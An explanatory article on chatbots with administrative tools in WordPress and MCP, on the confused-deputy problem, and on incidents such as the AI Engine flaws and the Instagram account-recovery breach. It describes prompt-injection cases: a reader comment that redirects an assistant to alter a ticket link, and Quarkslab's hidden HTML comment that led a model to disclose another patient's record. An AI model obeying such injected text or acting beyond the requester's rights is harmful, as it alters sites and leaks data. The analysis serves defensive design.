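# Administrative functions exposed through chatbots and the risk of unauthorised content changes

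## How a website chatbot comes to hold administrative functions

A website chatbot is a program that answers questions in a chat window on a web page. Current ones usually use a language model, a neural network that takes text as input and produces text as output. The model can't look up or change a page on its own. It can do so once a developer connects it to functions in the surrounding software. Some of the functions that developers now connect used to require an administrator's login, such as editing an article, publishing a draft or deleting a comment. "Chatbot" here means the model, the chat window, and the software that stores the conversation and runs the functions, taken together.

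The model receives all its input as text. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) lists the parts as a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions; the earlier messages in the conversation; and any further text that the software has fetched, such as a page of the site. To let the model act, a developer adds tools, which are functions that the software offers to the model. Each tool has a tool description that gives its name, a sentence or two on what it does, and the arguments it takes. The model can then produce a tool call, which is structured output that names a tool and gives a value for each argument. The model only proposes the call, and the software runs it. A content action is a tool call that copies, creates, edits, publishes or deletes something on the site.

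A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads in the same stream, and it can't reliably tell them apart. This allows two kinds of attack. In direct prompt injection, a chat user's input makes the model depart from the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker's instructions are in a page, comment or tool result that the model reads, and the user may not know they are there.

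### Roles, permissions and an example magazine

A content-management system is the software a site's staff use to write, store and publish pages. WordPress is the most common one. Every WordPress account has a role, which is a set of permissions that WordPress calls capabilities. A subscriber can read the site and manage their own profile. A contributor can write drafts but can't publish them. An editor can change and publish anyone's work, and an administrator can also alter settings, install plugins (add-on programs) and manage accounts.

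Any action on such a site depends on two checks. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether that party may take the requested action. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) keep the terms apart because each maps to a different failure: a program may hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request. A contributor who logs in with the right password is authenticated but may not be authorized to edit the front page.

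An invented online magazine runs on WordPress, and its chatbot has four tools: search_pages, copy_page, edit_page and publish_page. The developer gave the chatbot one administrator account, which it uses to run these tools for everyone. A key or account shared in this way is a service credential. Four principals use the chat window. A principal is a person, organisation or program whose authority an action can rest on. The table below shows the permissions the magazine's rules give each principal, and the last row shows what the chatbot's account can do.

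| | search_pages | copy_page | edit_page | publish_page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous visitor | published pages | no | no | no |
| Contributor | published pages, her own drafts | her own drafts | her own drafts | no |
| Editor | every page | every page | every page | every page |
| Administrator | every page | every page | every page | every page |
| The chatbot's service credential | every page | every page | every page | every page |

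### One edit, from the message to the changed page

Suppose the editor has logged in and asks the chatbot to correct the opening date in an article about a museum.

1. Her browser sends the message to the chatbot's software, together with the cookie that identifies her login session. The software can look up the session at this point and find her role. It can also decide which tools to offer the model at all, and leave edit_page off the list when the person in the chat window is an anonymous visitor.

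2. The software puts together the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the conversation and the new message, and sends the lot to the model. The model needs to find the article, so it proposes search_pages with the word "museum". The software runs the search and returns the matches. A permission check fits here too: the software can limit the results to pages that the person asking may read, which matters once the site holds unpublished drafts.

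3. The model now produces a second call:

   ```json
   {
     "tool": "edit_page",
     "arguments": {
       "page_id": 482,
       "find": "opens on 12 May",
       "replace": "opens on 14 May"
     }
   }
   ```

Nothing in the call identifies who asked for it. Adding a "requested_by" field wouldn't help, because the model would fill it in from the same conversation as the rest of the call. The model might refuse to propose the edit, but it would generate that refusal without looking up anyone's permissions.

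4. The dispatcher, the part of the software that turns tool calls into running functions, reads the JSON and confirms that the arguments have the right form. It can also check whether this editor may change page 482. The login session and the exact argument values are both at hand here, which makes the dispatcher the natural place to ask.

5. The edit_page function sends a request to the content API, the interface through which programs read and write the site's pages, and attaches the service credential. The content API authenticates the credential and checks whether that account may edit page 482. It may, since it is an administrator's account. The editor doesn't come into this check.

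6. WordPress saves the text and the public page changes. A stricter site could hold the new version as a draft until somebody with the right to publish approves it. The software reports the result to the model, which writes a short confirmation for the editor.

The change went through, and the editor was entitled to make it. But the only permission check that certainly ran was in the content API, and it would have given the same result for an anonymous visitor. This set-up enforces the magazine's own rules only if the developer wrote them into the choice of tools, the dispatcher or an approval step.

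### Where the software runs

How easily a developer can add those rules depends partly on whose computer runs the dispatcher. Kaya and colleagues found two designs among the chatbot plugins they examined. In one, which WordPress plugins use, the plugin runs on the site's own server and calls the model provider (OpenAI, for instance) with a key the site owner pays for. In the other, a commercial service sits between the site and the provider. The visitor's browser connects to that company's servers, and the company manages the provider keys, settings and logs for a periodic fee.

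A dispatcher on the site's own server can check directly with WordPress who has logged in and what that user may do, though its developer does not have to include this check. A dispatcher on another company's servers can write to the site only across the network, using a credential supplied beforehand, and cannot see the login session unless the site sends it that information. Workato's *WordPress Content Operations MCP server*, a setup guide from a company that links business software together, describes one such credential. For a self-hosted WordPress site, the owner enters one username and one password, which should belong to an account with at least an Editor or Administrator role.

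WordPress has made the own-server design easier to set up. *What's new for developers April 2026* (WordPress Developer Blog, 2026) describes a Connectors screen in the admin area, where a site owner chooses a model provider through official plugins for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Volunteers and outside developers have published others, including one for Ollama, which runs models on the owner's hardware.

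### A common plug for tools

The magazine's developer wrote four tools for one chatbot. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, lets a developer write tools once and use them with many chatbots. An MCP server is a small program that offers tools in a standard format, and an MCP host is the application that contains the model. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) describes how they interact. The host connects to the server, receives the tools' names and plain-language descriptions, and places them in the model's context. When the model proposes a tool call, the host passes it to the server, which executes it and returns the result for the model to use in its answer.

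If the magazine moved its four tools to an MCP server, the dispatcher would forward calls to the server instead of running them, and the magazine would have one more place to check permissions. Other applications could also use the tools. For example, an editor could connect a desktop assistant such as Claude to the server and use the tools without opening the site's chat window.

### What content systems now let assistants do

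WordPress 6.9 introduced the Abilities API. WordPress (2025) defines an ability as a self-contained unit of functionality with stated inputs, outputs and permissions. An official package, the MCP Adapter, makes abilities available to models as MCP tools. *Abilities API improvements in WordPress 7.1* (WordPress, 2026) describes what happens when an ability is called. WordPress first notifies any logging code, then validates the input and checks the ability's permission, and only then runs the ability.

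No write function is on by default in WordPress's own software. WordPress Developer Blog's *From Abilities to AI Agents* (2026) lists three abilities that ship with version 6.9, which return information about the site, the current user and the server environment, and change nothing. The adapter's standard server withholds even these until a developer marks them as public. In July, gziolo (2026), in *Changeset 62737*, gave the three abilities a new general "public" flag, which defaults to false for any ability that doesn't declare it. WordPress (2026), in its note on the flag, promised that the adapter would use it from its next release. A site that installs that release should offer the three read functions without further configuration.

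WordPress' July *Merge Proposal* (2026) sketches an ability named core/manage-content that could publish a post or move it to the trash, and schedules it for version 7.2 or later. For version 7.1, which had a planned release date of 19 August 2026, it proposes only three more read abilities, covering settings, content and users. The developer note of 31 July lists only the original three abilities. The proposal also places protection against prompt injection out of scope. Abilities return stored text unchanged, and whoever builds the assistant must ensure that the model treats it as data.

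The adapter's standard server offers three general tools, which list the abilities, describe one, and execute one, with the name of the ability passed as an argument. A developer who lets the model use the execute tool therefore gives it access to every public ability on the site, and can't tell from the tool's name whether a call will read or delete. *WordPress MCP tools*, the documentation from WordPress VIP, a hosting service for large organisations, describes the same arrangement, with labels that mark each function as read, write or destructive write. According to that documentation, administrators must switch the toolset on for the organisation and again for the individual site application.

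An MCP client acts as a logged-in WordPress user, so each ability's permission check applies to that user. *From Abilities to AI Agents* recommends a dedicated account with limited capabilities, but its sample configurations log in as the administrator. A developer who copies them will end up with a credential much like the magazine's service credential, and every permission check will pass.

Site owners can already install write functions from third parties without waiting for version 7.2, but the defaults vary widely. *Enable Abilities for MCP*, a free plugin, switches on all its abilities at first activation, including those that create and edit posts, though it still checks the WordPress capabilities of the account in use. *Agent Abilities for MCP* has 153 abilities and exposes each one only after the owner turns it on. It acts as a WordPress user selected by the owner. The hosting company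 SiteGround offers a chat assistant inside WordPress that creates, updates and deletes posts and pages.

WordPress.com, Automattic's commercial hosting platform, has gone further than the WordPress software it runs on. It gave assistants read access in October 2025. On 20 March 2026 it added 19 write operations across posts, pages, comments, categories, tags and media, by the count in webhosting.today's *WordPress.com gives AI agents write access to your site* (2026). The operations need the user's approval and are limited by existing user roles, according to Nicastro's *WordPress.com Enables AI Agents to Write & Manage Content*, and Gilbane reports that the user has to confirm every step explicitly. The range has since grown to include templates, navigation menus and site settings, according to *WordPress MCP*, a list of the available tools from the software vendor Scalekit.

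These products are designed on the assumption that the user is the account holder or a colleague. The magazine's chatbot serves both staff and strangers through the same chat window. A confirmation step gives less protection there, because an anonymous visitor who asks for an edit will also confirm it.

### How many sites, how many tools

Kaya and colleagues searched for the markers of 17 chatbot plugins in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They found 10,417 sites in the August 2024 archive, about 0.027% of its domains, and 17,474 in the April 2025 archive, of which 5,266 used a WordPress plugin and 12,208 a commercial service. They deliberately excluded enterprise products such as Zendesk and Intercom. The counts include some chatbots that don't work. When the researchers checked 200 sites from the August 2024 list by hand, 125 had a chatbot that answered.

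Six of the 17 plugins supported tool use by April 2025. The study's figures for each of these plugins add up to roughly 13,000 sites, about three quarters of the total. The two most widely used let a developer connect custom tools that run code on the server, so a chatbot like the magazine's can be built with common software. The crawl can't show how many of those 13,000 sites have connected a tool that writes data, because tool settings don't appear in a page's public code.

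The usual figure for the number of tools is 177,436, which Surapani and colleagues repeat. It comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute who collected public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 from the code-hosting site GitHub and the MCP directory Smithery. Stein sorted them into tools that read, tools that analyse and tools that change something outside the model. The last group's share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the sixteen months. Stein could obtain download data for 3,854 servers with 42,498 tools, and a downloaded tool may never have been called. Two thirds of the published tools serve software development. Stein includes tools for building websites among the examples of medium-stakes actions. This rating is based on how consequential decisions are in the occupation a tool supports and doesn't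 consider whose credential the tool runs with.

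## The confused deputy problem and its two forms in chatbots

The magazine's content API would accept the museum edit from anyone, because every request reaches it through the chatbot's administrator account. In computer security, a program in the chatbot's position is called a confused deputy. It uses its own authority, at somebody's prompting, for a person who isn't entitled to the result. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) introduced the idea with an accident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story nearly true because he changed some inessential details.

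### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler was stored in a system directory named SYSX. To learn which features of the programming language people used, Tymshare's staff made the compiler record statistics in (SYSX)STAT, a file in the same directory. They gave it a "home files license", which allowed a program to write files in its own directory.

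Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory, in (SYSX)BILL. A customer learned that name and supplied it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because of the license, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considers several checks that could have been added. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but the name SYSX didn't exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with legitimate access to that directory might want output there. It could refuse only (SYSX)BILL, but it would then need a new version whenever another sensitive file was added to the directory. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff granted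 the license. To notice the problem, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources. The customer who ran it gave it his own authority, and the license supplied the rest. The compiler needed the license to write the statistics and the customer's authority to write the debugging output, but it couldn't tell the operating system which one it was using for a given write. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose, so a request to open (SYSX)BILL on the customer's authority would fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protection. When Hardy last wrote down the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen ANDs and ORs.

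### Joining the name to the permission

At Tymshare, a file name determined where the compiler would write, and a license, granted separately for another purpose, determined whether it could. Hardy's remedy is the object capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and permits its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and a customer who wanted debugging output would supply a capability for the output file. The customer would have no capability for the billing file, so he couldn't make the compiler write to it even if he knew its name.

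The magazine's edit_page tool takes a page number, which is a name in Hardy's sense. Anybody can type 482, but the permission to edit comes from the administrator account behind the tool. In a capability design, an editor who wanted a correction would give the chatbot a reference that carries permission to edit that one page, which a visitor would not have.

Hardy had a commercial interest in the remedy, since he worked for Key Logic, which built the capability-based operating system KeyKOS. He reports that such systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones built on access lists, which record who may use each object. He also warns that adding capabilities to the older mechanisms sometimes combined the disadvantages of both, which is a concern for a magazine that already uses WordPress roles. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework in the work they reviewed that applies capabilities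 all the way from the human user to the tool. They write that fitting capabilities to tasks described in ordinary language is unexplored. They also point out that a capability as broad as "the email API" still grants too much access. A capability to edit the whole magazine would also grant too much.

### The same fault in a web browser

Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) is a more familiar instance. After a user logs in, a website gives her browser a cookie, which the browser attaches to later requests to the site, whichever page triggered them. MITRE's *CWE-352*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives an example. A site lets users update their profiles and checks that each request belongs to a valid login session. An attacker builds a page containing a hidden form addressed to that site and a script that submits the form when the page loads. When a user who is still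 logged in visits the page, her browser attaches the cookie, the session check passes, and the site replaces her email address with the attacker's.

Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!* compares the browser to the compiler. The browser acts for the user, with her passwords, and also for the websites whose pages it displays, and nothing in a request shows which of them the browser is acting for. The essay calls this kind of authority "ambient", meaning that the surrounding software adds it to every request without anyone asking for it. The usual countermeasure is an unguessable value that the site places in its own form and expects to receive back. The attacker doesn't know the value, so the site rejects his form. The essay points out that the value is itself the authority to make the request and that the sender has to supply it explicitly, which brings the arrangement close to a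 capability.

In the Tymshare accident, the customer presumably had no right to overwrite the billing file, whereas a CSRF victim has the right to change her own email address but didn't ask to. This difference matters for chatbots because a check of the victim's permissions will pass however carefully the developer writes it.

### A visitor asks for a private draft

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, turn the Tymshare pattern into a formal condition. They write R for the permission relation, a set of ordered pairs. If the pair (A, B) is in R, then A has permission to access or influence B. "Agent" is their word for a model with tools, which here means the chatbot. A confused deputy attack occurs when the agent's action accesses a target for which

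$$(\text{user}, \text{target}) \notin R \quad \text{and} \quad (\text{agent}, \text{target}) \in R$$

In their example, an employee asks an agent for everybody's salaries. He doesn't have permission to access the personnel database, but the agent does, and it runs the query for him.

Suppose the magazine has an unpublished interview with the museum's director, page 517, and an anonymous visitor asks the chatbot to copy it. The search tool runs on the service credential, so it finds the draft. The model then proposes copy_page for page 517. The magazine's rules don't allow visitors to copy pages, so (visitor, 517) is not in R. The chatbot's account may copy every page, so (chatbot, 517) is in R, and both halves of the condition hold. The site now has a second copy of the draft, and if the tool result includes the text, the model may repeat it in the chat.

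The condition needs two adjustments before it fits the magazine. R records access in general, so a single pair can't express that a contributor may read the published page 482 but not edit it. The magazine therefore needs one relation for each tool, say R_copy and R_edit. The definition also requires the user to be authenticated, and Siu and colleagues class logged-out users as unauthenticated sources. Under a strict reading, a contributor's request for page 517 would meet the definition, but the anonymous visitor's would not. (Their framework would still count the visitor's copy as a violation if any of the draft's text reached the visitor, under a separate rule about information flow.) A public website can simply drop the authentication requirement and treat the anonymous visitor as a user with very few permissions.

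This is the escalation case, in which the person asking lacks a permission that the chatbot's credential has. It doesn't require trickery. The visitor made a plain request, and the model interpreted it correctly.

### An editor asks for a summary of comments

Now the editor logs in and asks the chatbot to summarise the readers' comments under the museum article, page 482. The search tool returns the article with its comments. One reader has written a comment addressed to AI assistants, telling them to replace the article's ticket link with a link to his own shop. The model follows this instruction and proposes an edit_page call, which the software runs, changing the link.

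The editor may edit page 482, so (editor, 482) is in R_edit and the formal condition does not hold. A dispatcher that checked her role before running the call would allow it. The content API would also allow it, even if the chatbot used a token with only her permissions instead of the administrator account. This is the unrequested-action case, in which the user has permission for the action but never asked for it, and other text caused the call.

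This attack resembles CSRF, but an anti-forgery value wouldn't stop it. The editor's message comes from the magazine's own chat page, so it would include a valid value, and the comment enters afterwards through a tool result. MITRE also suggests sending the user a separate confirmation request before a dangerous operation, which suits this case better.

Siu and colleagues cover this case under indirect prompt injection, which they define by two conditions. The model must have followed an instruction from an unauthenticated source, and the resulting action must not serve the user's task. The edit to the ticket link meets both. If the editor had asked the chatbot to apply corrections that readers had left in the comments, an edit based on a comment would serve her task, and the definition would rightly exclude it.

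They are less consistent about outside text that serves the task but still does damage. In one of their examples, a recipe page tells a shopping agent which payment card to use. They count that as a violation, although the purchase is what the user wanted. Under their combined formula, however, an instruction from any source is acceptable as long as the action serves the task. The magazine would have the same problem if the editor asked for readers' corrections and one reader supplied a false opening date.

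These conditions are also much harder to evaluate than R. Looking up a permission is ordinary access control. To apply the definition of indirect injection, the software would have to identify which piece of text caused the call, which Siu and colleagues describe as an open problem in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It would also have to determine whether the edit serves a request for a summary. They write that another model can approximate this judgment, but perhaps not consistently when an attacker is shaping the input.

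Writers disagree about whether to call the unrequested-action case a "confused deputy". Siu and colleagues reserve the term for escalation, while *DelegateGuard* (2026) applies it to an agent that uses its user's authority for another party because of something it read. The broader usage makes sense because the commenter had no right to edit the page. MITRE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')* defines the weakness as failing to preserve the original source of a request before forwarding it, which fits both cases. In the draft case, the visitor's identity is lost when the software attaches the service credential. In the comments case, the commenter's identity stops mattering earlier, when the software puts his words into the same prompt as the editor's.

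| | Escalation case | Unrequested-action case |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the chat window | anonymous visitor | editor |
| Request | copy the draft interview | summarise the comments |
| Tool call | copy_page on 517 | edit_page on 482 |
| Author of the instruction | the visitor | a commenter |
| (user, target) in R? | no | yes |
| (agent, target) in R? | yes | yes |
| Remedy | check the permission of the person asking before the call runs | have the editor confirm the exact edit, or withhold edit_page while the model reads comments |

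Neither remedy replaces the other. The visitor wants the copy and will confirm the request, so a confirmation step won't stop them. A permission check won't stop the comment from causing an edit that the editor is entitled to make, but it does limit edits to those the user is allowed to make. If a contributor had asked for the summary, the check would have blocked the edit to page 482.

### What changes when the deputy is a language model

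Surapani and colleagues name three differences between the agent case and the operating-system case. The agent chooses its actions probabilistically, and the choice depends on the prompt. Authority is spread over people, operators, software and outside services. The hostile request arrives as content in a document, an email or a tool response, whereas the compiler received an explicit request.

The fault is harder to find when the decision is probabilistic. Tymshare's compiler would have overwritten the billing file every time a customer gave it that name, so a single test would have exposed the problem. The magazine's chatbot may refuse to copy page 517, then copy it after a small change of wording. A developer who sees a few refusals has learned little about whether a permission check exists.

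The fault is harder to repair when authority is spread across several systems. At Tymshare, one operating system dealt with both the customer and the compiler, so the company could attempt a fix in one place. At the magazine, a fix may have to cover both the site's own server and a chatbot company's. Each additional program that handles a request can also lose the identity of the person who made it.

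The point about hostile content applies only to the comment, because in the case of the draft the visitor typed his request directly into the chat window. Hostile content is also less new than the comparison with 1988 suggests, since CSRF attackers already placed their requests inside web pages and waited for other people's browsers to send them.

In Hardy's account of the attempted fix, the compiler's programmers knew which lines of code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, so they could have each part specify whose authority it relied on. The magazine's developer cannot do this because the same model produces both the edit the editor asked for and the edit the commenter asked for.

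### Whether the model or the missing check is at fault

Security specialists disagree about the root cause. Quarkslab, a security company, holds that prompt injection is only the means of attack and that the underlying fault is missing authorization. It supports this with a demonstration using FailMed AI, a medical assistant it built for the purpose. A patient logs in as John Doe, patient 1. The model, Claude 3 Haiku, has a tool that returns the medical history for any patient number the model supplies.

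With a short system prompt, John could read another patient's record by asking for it by number. Quarkslab then added a sentence telling the model that it could access records only for the logged-in patient, and the same request failed. Next, John supplied an HTML file that looked like a diabetes study, containing a hidden comment that the analysis required the full history of patient 2. The model fetched and printed that record. The fix was made in the tool rather than the model. The tool now compares the patient number with the user ID in the login session and refuses if they differ. A shorter version removes the number from the tool's arguments and reads it from the session, so the model no longer supplies it. With the check in place, the hidden comment no longer worked, even with the weak system prompt restored.

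Quarkslab tested one home-made application with an old, small model and doesn't report how many times it ran each attack. That hardly weakens the case for the fix, because the comparison in the tool gives the same result whatever the model proposes. But the plain request and the hidden comment are both escalation cases, since John was never entitled to patient 2's record, and this limits the conclusion. Quarkslab did not test a doctor who may amend both patients' records and opens the same kind of file, containing an instruction to change one of them. A check of the doctor's permissions would not block that change.

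David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, takes the opposing view in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can stop it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the typed text as a command. He argues that language models have no equivalent protection, because a model makes no internal distinction between instructions and data and only predicts the next token, or fragment of text. He therefore calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy", unlike a classical confused deputy, which he says can be fixed.

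His wording varies in strength. In one place he writes that it is "very possible" that developers will never fully mitigate prompt injection, in another that the risk "can't be mitigated", and in the summary he uses the phrase "a good chance". He presents the claim about confusable deputies as his own argument ("I'd argue"), and it is best read as a well-informed prediction. His practical advice, which is close to Quarkslab's, is to use ordinary, deterministic code outside the model to constrain what the system can do. He adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

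One way to test the dispute is to imagine fixing each fault separately. If the magazine changed only its model, to one that separated instructions from data perfectly, the comment would no longer cause an edit. The visitor would still get his copy of the draft, because his request was a real instruction. If the magazine instead kept its ordinary model and added a perfect check of the user's permissions, the visitor's request would fail, but the comment would still change the ticket link. So Quarkslab is right about escalation, and David C is right that permission checks leave a risk when the user is entitled to act. Surapani and colleagues make a similar point when they call injection defence and authorization one problem seen from two directions, and warn that limiting authority without tracking the influence of untrusted text deals with only part of the cause.

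A defender of Quarkslab's position could argue for a broader view of authorization, in which a proper check would refuse an edit because the editor authorized only a summary. That is fair, but the check would have to rely on her request, which was a sentence in ordinary language. If another model interprets that sentence, the check is again vulnerable to manipulation.

David C passes on a rule from a discussion between the developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. This rule avoids the interpretation. Once the magazine's chatbot has read the comments, it may do only what a commenter may do. The ticket-link edit then counts as unauthorised under the formal condition, because (commenter, 482) is not in R_edit. The rule is inconvenient for the editor, who can't ask the chatbot to fix a typo in the same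 conversation after the summary unless the software clears the comments from the model's context or asks her to approve the change.

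## Functions that run without checking the caller

The visitor who asked for a copy of the magazine's draft interview needed the model to propose copy_page. If the function behind that tool accepted requests from anyone, he could have called it directly. A chatbot plugin's functions have web addresses, so a short script can call them without opening the chat window. Only a check in the function, or in the code directly in front of it, can block such a call. Several chatbot products have shipped without an adequate check, and in 2026 one such gap let strangers take over thousands of Instagram accounts.

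### A missing capability check

A WordPress plugin usually has functions that its pages call in the background, without reloading. WordPress developers call these AJAX actions. A chatbot plugin can use one to carry a visitor's message to the server, so strangers have to be able to call it. Its settings screens may use others, which only administrators should run. Anyone can write a request that names either kind, so each function has to look up the caller's capabilities itself. If the magazine's publish_page tool were an AJAX action, the check might look like this:

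```php
function publish_page_action() {
    if ( ! current_user_can( 'publish_pages' ) ) {
        wp_die( 'Not allowed.' );
    }
    // publish the page
}
```

If the developer leaves out the condition that checks the caller, the function still publishes pages for the editor. Someone testing the plugin from an administrator's account won't notice any difference.

Wordfence, which sells a WordPress firewall and keeps a database of plugin flaws, recorded this fault in the plugin AI ChatBot, also known as WPBot. According to Wordfence's *AI ChatBot &lt;= 4.8.9 and 4.9.2* (2023), people who hadn't logged in could run some AJAX actions that the developer had intended for users with higher privileges. The flaw is listed as CVE-2023-5533 in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. It affected versions up to 4.8.9 and was fixed in 4.9.1, but it came back in 4.9.2. WPScan's *AI ChatBot &lt;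 4.9.3* (2023), an entry in another database of plugin flaws, identifies the second appearance as the same vulnerability and gives 4.9.3 as the version that fixed it again. Neither entry explains how the check disappeared. Such a check is easy to lose because a release without it will pass every test in which an authorised person uses the plugin.

Wordfence scored the flaw's severity at 5.3 out of 10, but the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 9.8, according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2023-5533* (2023). The higher score is based on a serious loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which is hard to reconcile with Wordfence's "some of those actions". OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-5533*, a page that tracks changes to the record, has a February 2025 assessment that fits the lower score better. It rates the technical impact as partial and exploitation as "none", although it also classes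 the attack as automatable. The case is a clear example of the fault, but these records show no sign that anyone used it to damage a site.

### AI Engine's two flaws in 2025

AI Engine, a WordPress plugin with more than 100,000 active installations, includes an MCP server through which assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT can manage a site. Wordfence reported two flaws in access to that server in 2025. An attacker could exploit either one by sending commands directly to the server, without having to persuade a model, because an MCP server responds to any program that sends requests in the right format.

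Wordfence's own researchers found the first flaw on 21 May, and the company's *100,000 WordPress Sites Affected by Privilege Escalation via MCP in AI Engine* (2025) prints the code responsible. A site owner could protect the server with a bearer token, a secret string that admits whoever presents it. The plugin first checked whether the sender was logged in to WordPress and provisionally allowed or refused the request on that basis. If the owner had set a token, the plugin then looked for one in the request and admitted the sender if the two matched. But if the request contained no token, the provisional decision stood, so a logged-in user could get in by leaving the token out. On sites where the owner hadn't set a token, every logged-in user could get in.

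Anyone with a subscriber account, the lowest WordPress role, could edit or delete posts and comments, create accounts, change the site's options, or give their own account the administrator role. If the magazine let readers register in order to comment, every registered reader would have had such an account. The code checked that users were logged in but didn't check their role, because the developer had treated authentication as authorization.

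The commands behind the server apparently didn't check the caller's identity either. A subscriber's request still had the subscriber's identity attached when it reached wp_delete_post, which deletes posts, so a capability check there would have refused it. The permission checks in WordPress's Abilities API would have been a second barrier.

Jordy Meow, the plugin's developer, replied to Wordfence within an hour and released version 2.8.4 on 18 June. By default, this version allows access only to administrators, and if the site owner has set a token, it rejects requests without one. Wordfence noted that the flaw was critical only for sites whose owners had enabled the developer tools and then the MCP module, which is off by default.

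The second flaw, CVE-2025-11749, leaked the token itself. Wordfence's *100,000 WordPress Sites Affected by Privilege Escalation Vulnerability in AI Engine* (2025) traces it to a setting called "No-Auth URL", which made the token part of the MCP server's web address, so clients didn't have to send it separately. WordPress publishes an index of the addresses at which other programs can reach a site. Developers can keep an address out of the index by setting one parameter, but AI Engine's code didn't set it for these addresses. Anyone could therefore read the token in the index without an account on the site.

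This time the code checked for a token, and the check worked as written because the attacker's token was genuine. But a matching token shows only that the sender has a copy of it. In the code that Wordfence printed after the June repair, a request with the right token in its header runs under an administrator's account. The token was therefore a service credential for the whole site, and the site had published it. An attacker could use it to create an administrator account, then upload a plugin containing a back door, insert spam into the site's pages, or redirect its readers elsewhere.

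Wordfence's headline figure of 100,000 affected sites is the number of installations. The leak critically affected only sites whose owner had turned on No-Auth URL, which is also off by default. Wordfence gives no figure for those sites, but there were probably far fewer than 100,000. The length of the exposure is uncertain too. Wordfence lists every version up to 3.1.3 as vulnerable, but it also writes that the researcher Emiliano Versini reported the flaw one day after it entered the plugin. He reported it on 4 October, and Meow released the repaired version, 3.1.4, on 19 October. If the one-day interval is right, a site that updated immediately was exposed for about sixteen days.

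Attackers tried to use the flaw. Wordfence's database entry, *AI Engine &lt;= 3.1.3* (2025), mentions two attacks that the company's firewall blocked. A security notice from ADGM, the Abu Dhabi financial centre, lists "active exploitation attempts". These attempts don't establish that anyone took over a site.

The fix adds the missing parameter, which keeps the token out of the index from then on. Anyone who copied the token earlier still has it, so Wordfence told owners to replace it as well. The patched code still puts the token in the web address, which is a poor place for a secret because addresses tend to turn up in server logs and forwarded messages.

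In both flaws, Wordfence focused mainly on wp_update_user, a command that changes accounts but not pages. An attacker who uses it to make himself an administrator can then edit pages through the site's ordinary editing screens and pass every permission check. The tools that edit or publish pages are therefore not the only ones that can lead to an altered page on the magazine's site.

### The Instagram account-recovery breach

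The largest documented case also came through account control. In March 2026 Meta began offering an AI support assistant to all accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta advertised it under the heading "Solutions, not just suggestions", and it could reset passwords and do other account maintenance, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first report of the breach. Meta had a practical reason to build the assistant, because Instagram users who lost access to their accounts had long struggled to reach a person, according to a Reuters article carried by Khaleej Times, *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026).

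Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, describes the failure in its account recovery system, High Touch Support. A person locked out of an account could ask the system to email a password-reset link. The system should have rejected the request if the email address supplied differed from the one on the account, but it didn't compare the two properly and sent the link to the address supplied. Whoever received the link could set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides the password.

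This is the escalation case, since the recovery system had permission to reset the password and the stranger didn't. But Quarkslab's repair wouldn't work here, because it relied on the login session and a person who is locked out doesn't have one. Control of the registered email address is the evidence that they own the account, so a system that accepts any address has no evidence of ownership. A reset link resembles one of Hardy's capabilities, because it both identifies an account and lets its holder take control of it, and Meta's system sent one to people who could only name the account.

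#### What the hijackers did with the accounts

The best-known victim was the Obama White House account, which had been dormant since 2017. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports that the account began posting insults to President Trump and a claim that the White House was "under Shiite control". The account of the US Space Force's chief master sergeant posted pro-Iranian messages that compared the war in Iran with the Vietnam War. Hijackers also accessed the accounts of the beauty retailer Sephora and the home-security company SimpliSafe.

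Some of the hackers wanted to take user names rather than post. Short user names from Instagram's early years sell for large sums, and the hackers claimed to have taken names worth more than half a million dollars in total, according to Krebs on Security (2026). According to internal Meta documents that Isaac and Tan saw, over 3,500 accounts had their user names changed.

The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that Meta confirmed the hack of the Obama White House account, the most famous example, but disputed that the hacker used this method. Isaac and Tan, writing later, include the account among those the flaw affected. Because of this disagreement, the Space Force posts are the safer example of content that reached the public through the missing check.

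The hijackers logged in with a valid password, so Instagram treated them as the owners. Nothing in these reports suggests that the assistant wrote or published any of the posts. A magazine chatbot that could only search pages and reset staff passwords would be unable to edit or publish content, but someone who misused the password reset could still publish under the editor's name.

#### How many accounts

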